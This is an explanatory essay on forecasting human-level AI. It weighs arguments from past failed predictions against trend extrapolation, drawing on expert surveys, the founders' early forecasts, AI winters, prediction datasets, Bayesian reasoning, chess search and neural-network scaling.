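# Forecasting human-level AI from past failures or from recent progress

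## The two arguments and the terms they use

Human-level AI loosely means artificial intelligence that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Researchers have been predicting its arrival since the field began in the 1950s. They now mostly poll experts or project trends in computing power and test scores, and their forecasts range from next year to several centuries away.

Much of that spread comes from which part of AI's history forecasters trust. Some extrapolate from failure, meaning they infer from missed predictions and stalled research programmes that today's forecasts are probably too early as well. Others extrapolate from success, meaning they measure how fast AI has improved lately and project that rate forward.

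### A case from 2026

On January 1, 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions, many of the form "no earlier than" a given year. He reviewed the list in the middle of 2026 in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks 2026). He had predicted that before 2028 no robot would help elderly people get out of bed, wash and use the toilet, and that none would carry parcels from a van to the inside of a front door. He marked both predictions correct eighteen months early because more than eight of the ten years had passed without real visible progress, and he thinks the true dates are much later. He also predicted that a robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog would come no earlier than 2048, and one that understands people as a six-year-old does no earlier than 2050.

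In November of the same year, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, gave very different dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The milestone they care most about is the "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. All of them expect it in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. They were moved most by an estimate from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, that the AI company Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Their own model, which they had last used for a forecast less than three months earlier, had assigned almost no probability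 to such a speed-up.

Some of this gap exists because Brooks is writing about robots in cluttered houses and Lifland's group about work done at a desk. But Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the policy institute RAND, that even under a fixed definition, people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about dates.

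As of December 2026, both sides have evidence to cite. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, and that the best systems score 94% on FrontierMath, a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) of very hard mathematics. But large effects on GDP and employment have not appeared, and Brooks knows of no robot that can do even one of those care tasks repeatedly.

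### The arguments as premises

Muehlhauser, who reviewed AI forecasts in 2016 for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, describes meeting the argument from failure in roughly this form: people have over-hyped AI repeatedly, so today's projections are likely to be over-optimistic too. Spelled out, it runs:

1. Since the 1950s people have predicted that human-level AI was near, and every date that has come due has passed without it.
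2. Today's predictions resemble the earlier ones in whatever made those wrong.
3. Predictions that share the fault of earlier failures will probably fail as well.

So forecasters should discount today's near dates.

The economist Robin Hanson gave a full version of the argument from past failures in September 2019, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, published by AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on AI timelines. Hanson listed earlier booms of interest in AI in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s. He said the main evidence people offered in each boom was demonstrations that impressed them, and he saw no sign that the current boom was different. He thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, perhaps several.

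The premises give a reason to move a date later but no way to work out how much later, so the century doesn't follow from them. Anyone who wants a number has to bring in something else, as Hanson did (discussed below).

The argument from success does produce a date:

1. Some measure of AI capability has grown at a known rate over recent years.
2. Whatever has caused that growth will go on causing it, about as strongly, until the date in question.
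3. A certain level of the measure amounts to human-level AI, or leads to it.

So human-level AI will arrive at about the time the projected line reaches that level.

Fitting a rate to past measurements and projecting it forward in this way is called trend extrapolation. A careful version also examines what causes the trend, as Benjamin Todd's forecasts do. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030 because four drivers of progress would all keep working through 2028. The drivers were pretraining (the first, largest round of training, mostly on text), reinforcement learning (training by reward on particular tasks), extra computation while a model answers, and the surrounding software that lets a model act as an agent. Todd writes that all four had kept working as of October 2026.

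### What each argument needs

In the argument from failure, "resemble" has to mean that current forecasts share whatever caused the old ones to fail, since any two forecasts are alike in some respects. Hanson says that people in the 1960s thought a machine able to play chess must be able to do anything, because they did not appreciate the range of tasks and settings that people deal with. If that is why their forecasts failed, someone who reasons from AI's results in mathematics to AI that can do every job may be repeating the mistake.

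If the early programmes failed instead because they were small and poorly funded, today's programmes resemble them much less. Muehlhauser cites the AI scientist Stuart Russell, who observed that once several applications became valuable enough to sell, industry probably put more into AI in five years than governments had since the field began. That was in 2016, and spending has grown enormously since. Earlier booms had far less money, but that difference hardly matters if they failed for lack of ideas.

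Hanson proposed settling the matter by checking whether the most impressive present result is out of line with the most impressive past ones. In 2019 he applied this test to AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the best human players of the board game Go. He judged it a real jump, but no bigger than others in seventy years of computing. The test was fair, and it is harder for the argument from failure to pass in 2026, when the results include solutions to open mathematical problems that human specialists had failed to solve.

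The first worry about the argument from success is that the causes of recent progress may stop. The field has been through "AI winters", periods when research slowed and went dormant. Sarma and colleagues think another is plausible, and list a technical plateau, shortages of computing power, tighter credit, public backlash and regulation as possible triggers. People can also decide to end a trend, which is why Lifland's group attach a condition about deliberate slowdowns to their forecast.

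The other worry is about the link between the measure and the target, and it applies even if the trend continues unchanged. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about the dangers of AI, concedes that projecting a steady line for another year or two often works. The difficulty is knowing which abilities a given point on the line corresponds to. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, improves smoothly enough to plot, but nobody could have said in advance which level of perplexity corresponds to which level of skill at chess, so developers had to run the models to find out.

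A forecaster can also extrapolate the wrong trends. Erdil's *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025) reprints a table that the AI researcher Andrew Ng made in 2016 of what AI could and couldn't do. The table omits programming, mathematics, image generation and answering questions, the abilities people cared about by 2025. Someone who extrapolated from the 2016 abilities would have expected them to improve and missed the new ones. Erdil concludes that forecasters who only extrapolate from present abilities will be too cautious, which is the opposite of the error that the argument from failure warns against.

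### The outside view and the inside view

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred among comparable past cases. The reference class is the set of cases a forecaster chooses to count as comparable. A forecaster taking the outside view judges a new case by the base rate in its reference class and leaves aside most of what makes the case special. A forecaster taking the inside view reasons from the causes at work in the case itself, such as how much computation the human brain seems to need or what training data exist for a given job.

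The outside view depends on a base rate from a reference class, but it includes no rule for choosing the class, and reasonable people choose differently. One possible class is Hanson's three earlier booms. None of them ended in human-level AI, so the base rate is zero out of three, and the outside view is to expect the same again. Another is recent forecasts of AI progress. Todd scored eighteen months of them and found that the public, AI experts and especially superforecasters (people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics) had expected slower progress than occurred. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Forecasts in this class err on the late side, so the outside view is to move today's dates earlier.

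Human-level AI can arrive for the first time only once, so until it does, Hanson's class must consist entirely of misses. An observer in 2019 would have found zero successes out of three whether human-level AI was ten years away or five hundred.

The argument from failure corresponds only roughly to the outside view, and the argument from success only roughly to the inside view. Trend extrapolation resembles the outside view because it uses past measurements and can ignore what produced them, but believing that the trend will last usually requires a view about causes. Erdil distinguishes extrapolating past capabilities, by whatever method, from reasoning from first principles about how hard each task is. He trusts extrapolation more for the rate of improvement on tasks AI can already do at some minimal level, and first principles more for tasks it cannot yet do at all. This division seems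 sensible, although first-principles estimates depend on quantities that nobody can measure well.

### How the definition moves the date

Most forecasts are given as a median, which is the year a forecaster thinks is equally likely to be too early or too late or, for a group, the middle answer. Two medians are comparable only if they are about the same thing, and often they aren't.

In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,778 researchers answered questions about the future of the field. Some gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", or HLMI, which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They were told to think about feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. Others gave dates for "full automation of labor", when, for any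 occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people.

The combined answers give a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. As defined, the two targets are nearly the same, since an occupation is made up of tasks. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation also requires economic deployment, but the question covers only whether the machines could be built. The difference in phrasing is a likelier cause of the 69-year gap. Hanson had noticed a smaller inconsistency of this sort in an earlier survey and took it as a reason to distrust the dates altogether.

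The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute polls regularly, uses another definition. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by several conditions. The system must be on sale, and running it may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must beat a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The panellists forecast when more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists.

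| Term | What machines must be able to do | Cost limit | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (AI Impacts) | Every task, better than human workers | Below human cost | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor (AI Impacts) | Every occupation, better than human workers | Below human cost | 2116 |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | 90% of non-physical tasks in each desk occupation, at 90th-percentile level | Five times human cost | 2050, if before 2100 |

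The LEAP experts' median date for AGI is three years later than the median for HLMI, despite their answering two and a half years later and using a definition that should make the date earlier, since it leaves out physical work and allows a much higher cost. Their date also assumes that AGI comes before 2100, which the median expert gives only an 80% chance. If it does, the median expert gives a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. If the group's medians are treated as one person's forecast, multiplying these gives an unconditional chance of 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the even-odds year around 2057. Different people answered the two surveys, so it isn't possible to say how much of the difference is due to the definition and how much to the respondents.

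Forecasters can set these thresholds almost anywhere. Muehlhauser suggested counting a machine as HLMI if it matched the median worker in 95% of occupations after six months of training or less, even if it cost up to 10,000 times as much as a person. He noted that someone worried about jobs might prefer a threshold of 70% of occupations at the same cost as a person. Machines could easily reach these two thresholds many years apart.

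### Late dates from measured progress

Extrapolating from success can give a late date. Hanson, the economist best known for the argument from failure, made such an extrapolation himself. As Erdil recounts, Hanson asked AI experts in 2012 how far the field had moved toward human-level ability over the previous twenty years, extended that rate, and estimated that reaching it would take a century or longer. The date was late because the experts reported so little progress.

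Many forecasters use both arguments. In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He bases the early part of that range mainly on METR's measurements of time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete at a stated success rate. Time horizon has been growing exponentially. He leaves some probability for dates after 2045 partly because he doubts his own reasoning and partly because some people he considers smart believe the outside view.

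## Doubting new forecasts because old ones failed

The case for doubting current forecasts that human-level AI will arrive soon starts from a few famous predictions, mostly by founders of the field. Their dates passed without human-level AI. But people often quote these predictions loosely, so the original wording matters, and the usual examples leave out researchers who expected slow progress.

### The founders' predictions

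In November 1957 Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI who later won the Nobel prize in economics, gave a banquet speech that he had written with his colleague Allen Newell. In the published text, *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) announced that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create". They expected machines to handle the same range of problems as the human mind in "a visible future", but gave no date. They also made four narrower predictions for the next ten years: a computer would be the world's chess champion, a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, a computer would write music that critics admired, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

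None of the four predictions had clearly come true by 1967. The chess prediction took until 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, and AI began solving important open problems in mathematics in large numbers only in the 2020s. Simon acknowledged that he had little to go on. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes his list of working programs, which included one that could tell an O from an A and one that found proofs of theorems, and his warning that successful examples were "still very few".

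Simon's other famous line, from 1960, is that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser read it in context and doubts that Simon meant anything like human-level AI, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. This seems too generous. Comparative advantage concerns how to divide work efficiently, and people can have one even if machines are better at everything. So the passage is compatible with the forecast that people usually attribute to Simon.

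The mathematician I. J. Good gave the clearest series of dates. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain, if anyone built one within a century, would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which would put it between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he guessed that machines would set off an explosion in science in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity in about 1994, plus or minus ten years. If the last two forecasts describe roughly the same event, it went from sixteen years away in 1962 to twenty-four years away in 1970.

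In 1961 Marvin Minsky, one of the organisers of the 1956 workshop that launched AI research, said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was 33 at the time and died in 2016. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved".

The most quoted prediction is probably not genuine. Darrach (1970), a *Life* magazine article about the robot Shakey, quoted Minsky as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. Two historians of AI, Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier, report that he wrote a rebuttal at the time, and in an interview published in 1997 he said that Darrach had made the quotation up. Muehlhauser also lists errors in the article. Darrach misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald",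 and thought Shakey could travel about the moon for months, when according to Crevier it could barely manage a straight corridor. In 2016 Muehlhauser was still asking whether a copy of Minsky's rebuttal survives, so the matter isn't settled, but anyone counting failed forecasts should leave this one out.

The optimists did not persuade everyone. Gigerenzer and Goldstein note that psychologists and mathematicians heavily criticised the 1957 speech. At a 1961 panel discussion, Minsky and another founder, John McCarthy, tried to make John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, more hopeful, but he replied that he was "not at all converted". Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and helped organise the 1956 workshop, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. Muehlhauser adds that the great majority of early AI publications give no timescale,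 and that sceptics may have had less reason to give one.

### The 1972 survey and the AI winters

The views of ordinary researchers show up better in a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists in or close to the field, which the AI researcher Donald Michie reported in 1973. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought they would take longer (the figures are rounded).

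Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that the median answer, about fifty years, was further off than the median in almost every later survey. The survey was crude. Respondents seem to have had only five options, so some who would have said thirty-five years may have rounded up to fifty, and nobody seems to have asked how confident they were. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* adds that it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself. Even so, the answers don't seem wildly optimistic. When Grace wrote, in January 2015, almost three quarters of the answers could still have come true. The fifty-year mark passed in 2022, so about three in five have now missed, but the largest of the three groups, those who said more than fifty years, has not missed.

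Governments were already withdrawing money by the time of the poll. In 1966 a US advisory committee found that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that nobody was likely to soon, and the government cancelled its funding. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks had severe limits, and money for that line of research dried up too. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill gave the British government a critical report on AI, and the government ended support for the field at all but two universities. The US defence research agency DARPA cut its AI spending at about the same time. Historians disagree about how severe this first "AI winter" was. Nils Nilsson, himself an early AI researcher, calls roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes".

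AI funding recovered with the rise of expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to one narrow job. One of them, R1, configured orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Britain restored the funding it had cut after Lighthill's report, and the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, before a second AI winter began.

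Muehlhauser thinks people are mostly wrong to count this boom as another failed promise of human-level AI, as they often do. The hype he found was about useful narrow products. At the height of the boom, senior researchers who remembered the 1960s were warning their colleagues, and they introduced the phrase "AI winter" at a panel in 1984. People who doubt today's methods can fairly cite the collapse as evidence that a method can make money for years and then stall. But it adds almost nothing to the list of missed dates for human-level AI, because hardly anyone had given one.

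### Ninety-five dated forecasts

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tried to study past forecasts more systematically than a list of anecdotes allows. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave some date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year. He used the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, the year given a 50% probability if there was one, and the median expert's date for a group. If someone had dated only a weaker or a stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged. People who think AI is impossible give no date, so the most pessimistic people are left out.

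The coding rules make some difference to the results. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* notes that under these rules "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could be coded as dates fifty years apart. AI Impacts removed duplicates and summary results from large surveys. Instead of using Armstrong's coding, it recorded the year by which each statement implied that AI was more likely than not. The median was 2037, compared with 2030 under his coding of the same cleaned data.

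Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasts of human-level AI often differed by fifty years or more. Of the 95 forecasts, 34 placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the forecast was made, including 21 of the 62 by experts and 13 of the 33 by non-experts. Graphs of the expert forecasts, the non-expert forecasts and the 15 forecasts that had already failed all looked similar. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts added nothing, and that recent forecasts probably suffered from the same errors as the failed ones. They had expected this because psychological research finds that experts judge well when a task repeats and they learn quickly whether they were right, and people who forecast human-level AI have neither advantage.

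The comparison of experts with non-experts turned out to be a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. It had a column for whether a prediction rested on "expert authority", meaning somebody's unexplained expert judgement, and 62 entries carried that label, the same as the number of supposed experts. As a result some people, including Good and Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups. Armstrong then recomputed the figures for four groups that AI Impacts had sorted by occupation:

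| Forecasters | Expect AI in 10–25 years | Expect AI after more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on general AI (AGI) | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The samples are tiny, and Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but the groups whose members presumably chose their occupation out of enthusiasm for the subject give the earliest dates. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but argued that the broader conclusion survives, since experts still disagree widely, many of their past predictions have failed, and the psychology of expertise still suggests that they should do badly. That is fair for individual forecasts, because if they are a century apart, most of them must be badly wrong, but the middle of the group could still be roughly right.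 Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) had also repeated the mistaken finding in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, two years before Grace caught it.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* uses an invented case to explain a subtler problem with the resemblance between failed forecasts and all forecasts. Suppose that for thirty years people have always split their forecasts evenly between ten, twenty and thirty years ahead. For example, they might have made one of each in 1980, 1990 and 2000. By the end of 2010, all three forecasts from 1980 have failed, along with two from 1990 and only the ten-year forecast from 2000. The failures are therefore three ten-year forecasts, two twenty-year forecasts and one thirty-year forecast, while the full set has three of each. If forecasting habits never change, failed forecasts should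 be shorter on average than the full set, because fewer of the long ones have had time to fail. A match between the two suggests that habits did change, so it can't support the inference that Armstrong and Sotala drew from it.

A direct comparison by date works better. AI Impacts found that forecasts made before and after 2000 have similar spreads of waiting times, and the differences could be due to chance. The six forecasts in the cleaned data from before 1980 are exceptions. All six gave waits shorter than the overall median of thirty years, which would happen by chance with a probability of about (1/2)^6, or 1.6%. So the founders were more optimistic than their successors. Forecasters from the 1980s on look fairly alike, although most of the forecasts were made within about twenty years, which left little time for them to diverge.

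### Who got into the sample, and which biases it shows

Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 forecasts in the cleaned data, about 70%, came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and a series of interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Contractors working with MIRI collected the forecasts, and one of the futurists co-founded MIRI, so the contractors may simply have found the people they already knew about. By 2018 AI Impacts knew of around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Any pattern in 65 or 95 of them deserves caution, whether or not it helps the optimists.

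AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) finds two of the suspected biases plausible. Optimists are more likely to enter the field and become its experts, which might make a group's median forecast around two decades earlier. People who expect strikingly near dates are also more likely to publish them, which might make the median earlier by somewhat less than another decade. There is some direct evidence for the publishing effect. Ordinary AI researchers whom Kruel interviewed had a median forecast of 2062, compared with 2051 for similar people who made public statements. Among AGI researchers, however, the interview median was two years earlier than the median for public statements. Since nobody yet knows the true date, these comparisons show only how groups of forecasters differ, and both groups could be too early or too late.

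The best-known suspicion about AI forecasts is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Pattie Maes of MIT once looked at everyone she could find who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers, and each had picked roughly the year of their own seventieth birthday. The writer Kevin Kelly turned this into the "Maes-Garreau law" in 2007, though by then nobody had the data. Armstrong and Sotala tested it on 55 AI forecasts for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy. Only 12 of the predicted dates, or 22%, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts reasoned that if people timed their forecasts to their own deaths, older forecasters would predict much shorter waits, but it found a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted wait, which is practically zero. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau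 Law* suggests that the effect may still hold for predictions of mind uploading, which might save the forecaster's life directly.

### Whether AI has always been twenty years away

The joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away has some support, since 34 of 95 forecasts were for a wait of 16 to 25 years. But most forecasts fell outside that range, and in 1972 the typical researcher in Michie's poll expected a wait of up to fifty years.

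For two decades after that, hardly anyone published a date for human-level AI. The collection holds only three individual forecasts from 1971 to 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Both men extrapolated the growth of computing power to predict when it would reach the estimated power of the brain. Muehlhauser came across several forecasts that the search had missed, but his reading of the histories is consistent with this gap. He found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as something to expect in the medium term, partly because they had learned from the earlier embarrassment.

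Even a forecaster who did say "twenty years" every year isn't necessarily foolish. AI Impacts notes that under some reasonable starting beliefs, the expected wait doesn't shrink as time passes. The simplest is that the yearly chance is constant. Someone who thinks human-level AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year will always give it even odds of arriving within the next twenty years. They would be wrong, though, to ignore evidence that the yearly chance has changed.

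### What a bad record licenses

Suppose someone starts by giving human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. They then hear optimists predict that it will. Suppose also that these optimists are so eager that they would make the prediction with probability 0.8 if it were true and with probability 0.7 if it were false. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new probability as

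(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.7) = 0.08 / 0.71 ≈ 0.11

The prediction raises the probability from 10% to about 11%. If the optimists were equally likely to make it whether or not AI was coming, the probability would stay at 10%. It would fall below 10% only if the optimists were more likely to predict AI when it isn't coming than when it is, and nothing in the historical record suggests that. So a listener who decides that AI forecasters are worthless should return to their earlier belief, rather than move toward "never" or even "a century".

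Simon's forecast that a computer would be world chess champion by 1967 failed, but a computer beat the world champion thirty years later. Anyone who had concluded from the failed forecast that computers would never win would have been wrong.

Past forecasts all failed, so we can use them to estimate how often people predict AI when it isn't coming (the false-alarm rate), but not how often they would predict it if it were. The calculation needs both probabilities, but the false-alarm rate alone limits how much any forecast can raise a listener's belief. If the rate is 0.7, a forecast can raise a 10% belief to at most 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7), or about 14%, even if optimists were certain to predict AI when it really was near.

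This is why it matters whether people have "always" said human-level AI is twenty years away. In 1972, 27% of researchers wrongly expected it within 20 years. With a false-alarm rate of 27%, hearing such a forecast from one researcher picked at random could raise a listener's belief from 10% to as much as 29%. The rarer false alarms were in the past, the more attention a new forecast deserves, and the silence from 1971 to 1992 means they were rarer than the joke implies.

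A sceptic can reply that forecasts made during a boom should be compared with forecasts from earlier booms, when the founders were most confident and the false-alarm rate among prominent people was presumably much higher. That seems right for prominent people, and it is a good reason to take an enthusiastic founder's date less seriously than a survey's.

Today's forecasters may have better evidence than earlier ones, but the quality of a forecast is harder to judge when it is made than in hindsight. Armstrong and colleagues examined the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth College workshop, whose organisers thought that ten men working for a summer could make a significant advance on problems such as getting machines to use language and form abstractions. The organisers had built or designed computers, solved hard technical problems before, and divided the work sensibly. By every reasonable standard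 of 1955, their forecast looked more reliable than the later criticism by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider, but Dreyfus was far closer to the truth.

Armstrong and Sotala themselves advised widening the uncertainty around any date, which adds probability to earlier years as well as later ones. To justify moving a forecast in just one direction, a listener has to identify a bias that calls for that shift and estimate its size. If AI Impacts' guesses are about right, someone who hears a date of 2030 from a self-selected group of enthusiasts might adjust it to 2050 or a little later, a much smaller shift than Hanson's century or more.

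When 1978 passed without human-level AI, that was some evidence that the problem was harder than the most hopeful people thought. It would have been equally strong evidence if Good had never made a forecast. A forecaster who wants to use this evidence therefore has to count the years people spent trying, whether or not anyone had predicted success in them.

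## Whether an early success is a step toward the goal

When a predicted date passes without human-level AI, we learn that the forecaster misjudged the timing, but not what was wrong with the programs that had made the forecaster hopeful. A few critics in the 1960s examined the programs themselves and argued that solving a simplified version of a problem is little evidence that the same approach will solve the full one.

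The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus defined the first-step fallacy as the belief that researchers have been "inching along a continuum" toward AI since their first programs, so that any improvement counts as progress (quoted in Mitchell 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*). He took the term from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on machine translation. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, said it was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

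The claim that an early success is not a step toward the goal can mean that the method would solve the full problem but needs far more computation than anyone has. It can also mean that the full problem requires something the method lacks, just as getting to the moon requires more than climbing better. Faster computers help only with the first problem.

### Translation and Dreyfus's 1965 report

In Bar-Hillel's best-known example, from 1960, a boy looks for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." A reader knows that the pen is a playpen because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Dictionaries and grammars don't contain that fact, and Bar-Hillel thought it was hopeless to try to give a machine all the general knowledge that translation requires. So a program that translated easy sentences with a dictionary and grammar had not begun to solve the hard part, which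 was using that knowledge.

Bar-Hillel was right about the programs of his day. Claude Shannon, who was more hopeful about AI, also wrote in 1963 that first-rate translation would need some primitive notion of meaning. But Bar-Hillel was wrong about machines in general. Mitchell, herself a sceptic, lists translation among hundreds of languages as one of the things that have turned out relatively easy for machines, and current language models correctly interpret his sentence about the box and the pen. They learned enough general knowledge from enormous amounts of text that nobody had to write it down for them.

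Dreyfus made a broader case in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, his 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. He saw early success followed by unexpected difficulty in game playing, translation, problem solving and pattern recognition. He argued that people can keep a whole situation in view without attending to every part, pick out what matters, tolerate ambiguity and recognise resemblances, while the programs could only work through explicit alternatives by explicit rules.

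Dreyfus's account of AI in the 1960s held up well. The programs translated badly, recognised few patterns and, as he said, played poor chess. Muehlhauser expected little from a philosopher who had written his dissertation on Heidegger, but after reading the report he judged its criticisms largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He also found that AI researchers hardly answered it, and often misrepresented it when they did. The expert systems of the 1980s later failed in much the way Dreyfus described. According to Mitchell, the specialists who wrote their rules relied on common sense that they didn't know they were using, so it never got into the programs.

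Other claims in the report did not last. Dreyfus often wrote that a "digital computer" could not do something when he meant one running the rule-based programs of the time. He was mostly right about those programs, which nobody ever got to translate well or cope with everyday situations. But he was mostly wrong about digital computers in general, since neural networks running on them now translate, recognise images and handle ambiguous sentences. The evidence from chess went against him sooner. He lost to MIT's Mac Hack in 1967, and thirty years later a program that won mainly by explicit search beat the world champion.

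Other early critics were less convincing. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that machine intelligence was incompatible with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems in mathematics. Muehlhauser found Taube so unconvincing that he stopped reading after four chapters. Muehlhauser thinks he would have found Dreyfus compelling if he had read him in 1965, but he isn't sure he would have bothered to.

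Shannon, one of the founders, had similar doubts. At a panel discussion in 1961 he said that pattern recognition, judgment and insight were unusually difficult for computers, and that solving such problems efficiently might take a type of computer that did not yet exist. He imagined a machine whose components worked in groups, with no single component doing an easily described job. It would deal naturally with patterns and vague similarities. This describes a modern neural network well, although these networks run as programs on ordinary digital chips, many of them working in parallel.

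In the same year, as Mitchell notes, Shannon confidently expected something close to a science-fiction robot to emerge from the laboratory within 10 or 15 years. He thought existing methods were inadequate but better ones would arrive soon. So someone can accept everything Dreyfus wrote about a method and still expect human-level AI soon, if they think a better one is close.

### Search in chess

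Chess is the clearest case of a first step that says little about the next one.

A player usually has about 35 legal moves. To look one half-move ahead (one turn by one player), a program must consider about 35 positions. Each of those leads to about 35 more, so looking *d* half-moves ahead means considering about 35^*d* positions:

- 4 half-moves: 35^4 ≈ 1.5 million positions
- 8 half-moves: 35^8 ≈ 2.25 trillion positions

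Searching eight half-moves ahead in chess takes 1.5 million times as much work as searching four. A computer that examined a million positions a second would need a second and a half for the shorter search and 26 days for the longer one. Success with the shorter search therefore did not mean that a machine several times faster could search several times further. Each extra half-move requires a computer 35 times as fast, which is about five doublings of speed, or ten years if speed doubles every two years.

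Researchers call this growth the combinatorial explosion. Muehlhauser quotes a 1982 article in *Fortune* that linked it to the first-step fallacy. According to the article, when people tried to take the next step after a simple system, they had usually discovered that the explosion made it impractical.

But the combinatorial explosion only delayed a computer chess champion. Programmers found that once a program finds one reply that refutes a move, it can skip the other replies. At best, this shortcut cuts a search 8 half-moves deep from 2.25 trillion positions to about 3 million. Engineers also built much faster machines, and Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second.

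Deep Blue could only play chess, so the early chess programs were a step toward a champion chess program but hardly a step toward general intelligence.

### Methods that improve with more computing power

Neural networks learn from examples instead of following rules that people write. Mitchell recounts that in the 1980s and 1990s they worked on relatively simple problems but couldn't scale up to complex ones. They looked like another first step that would lead no further. Around 2010, large collections of data, fast parallel chips and better training methods let them handle harder problems, and networks descended from the old ones soon did well at speech recognition, image recognition, translation and game playing.

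An observer in 1990 who dismissed both expert systems and neural networks as dead ends would have been right about expert systems but wrong about neural networks. The demonstrations would not have helped much to tell them apart, since both worked on small problems and failed on large ones. But an expert system improved when a specialist wrote more rules, and more computing power could not supply the rules that specialists had left out. A neural network could improve with more data if it had the computing power to use them.

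In 2020 a group at OpenAI found that a language model's error at predicting text fell smoothly as the computation used to train it grew over many factors of ten. The error was roughly proportional to *C*^−0.05, where *C* is the training computation, so ten times the computation cut the error by about 11%. Chess search is similar, because each further gain also multiplies the computation needed. But better prediction of text has come with improvement at a great many tasks, whereas an extra half-move of search helps only with chess.

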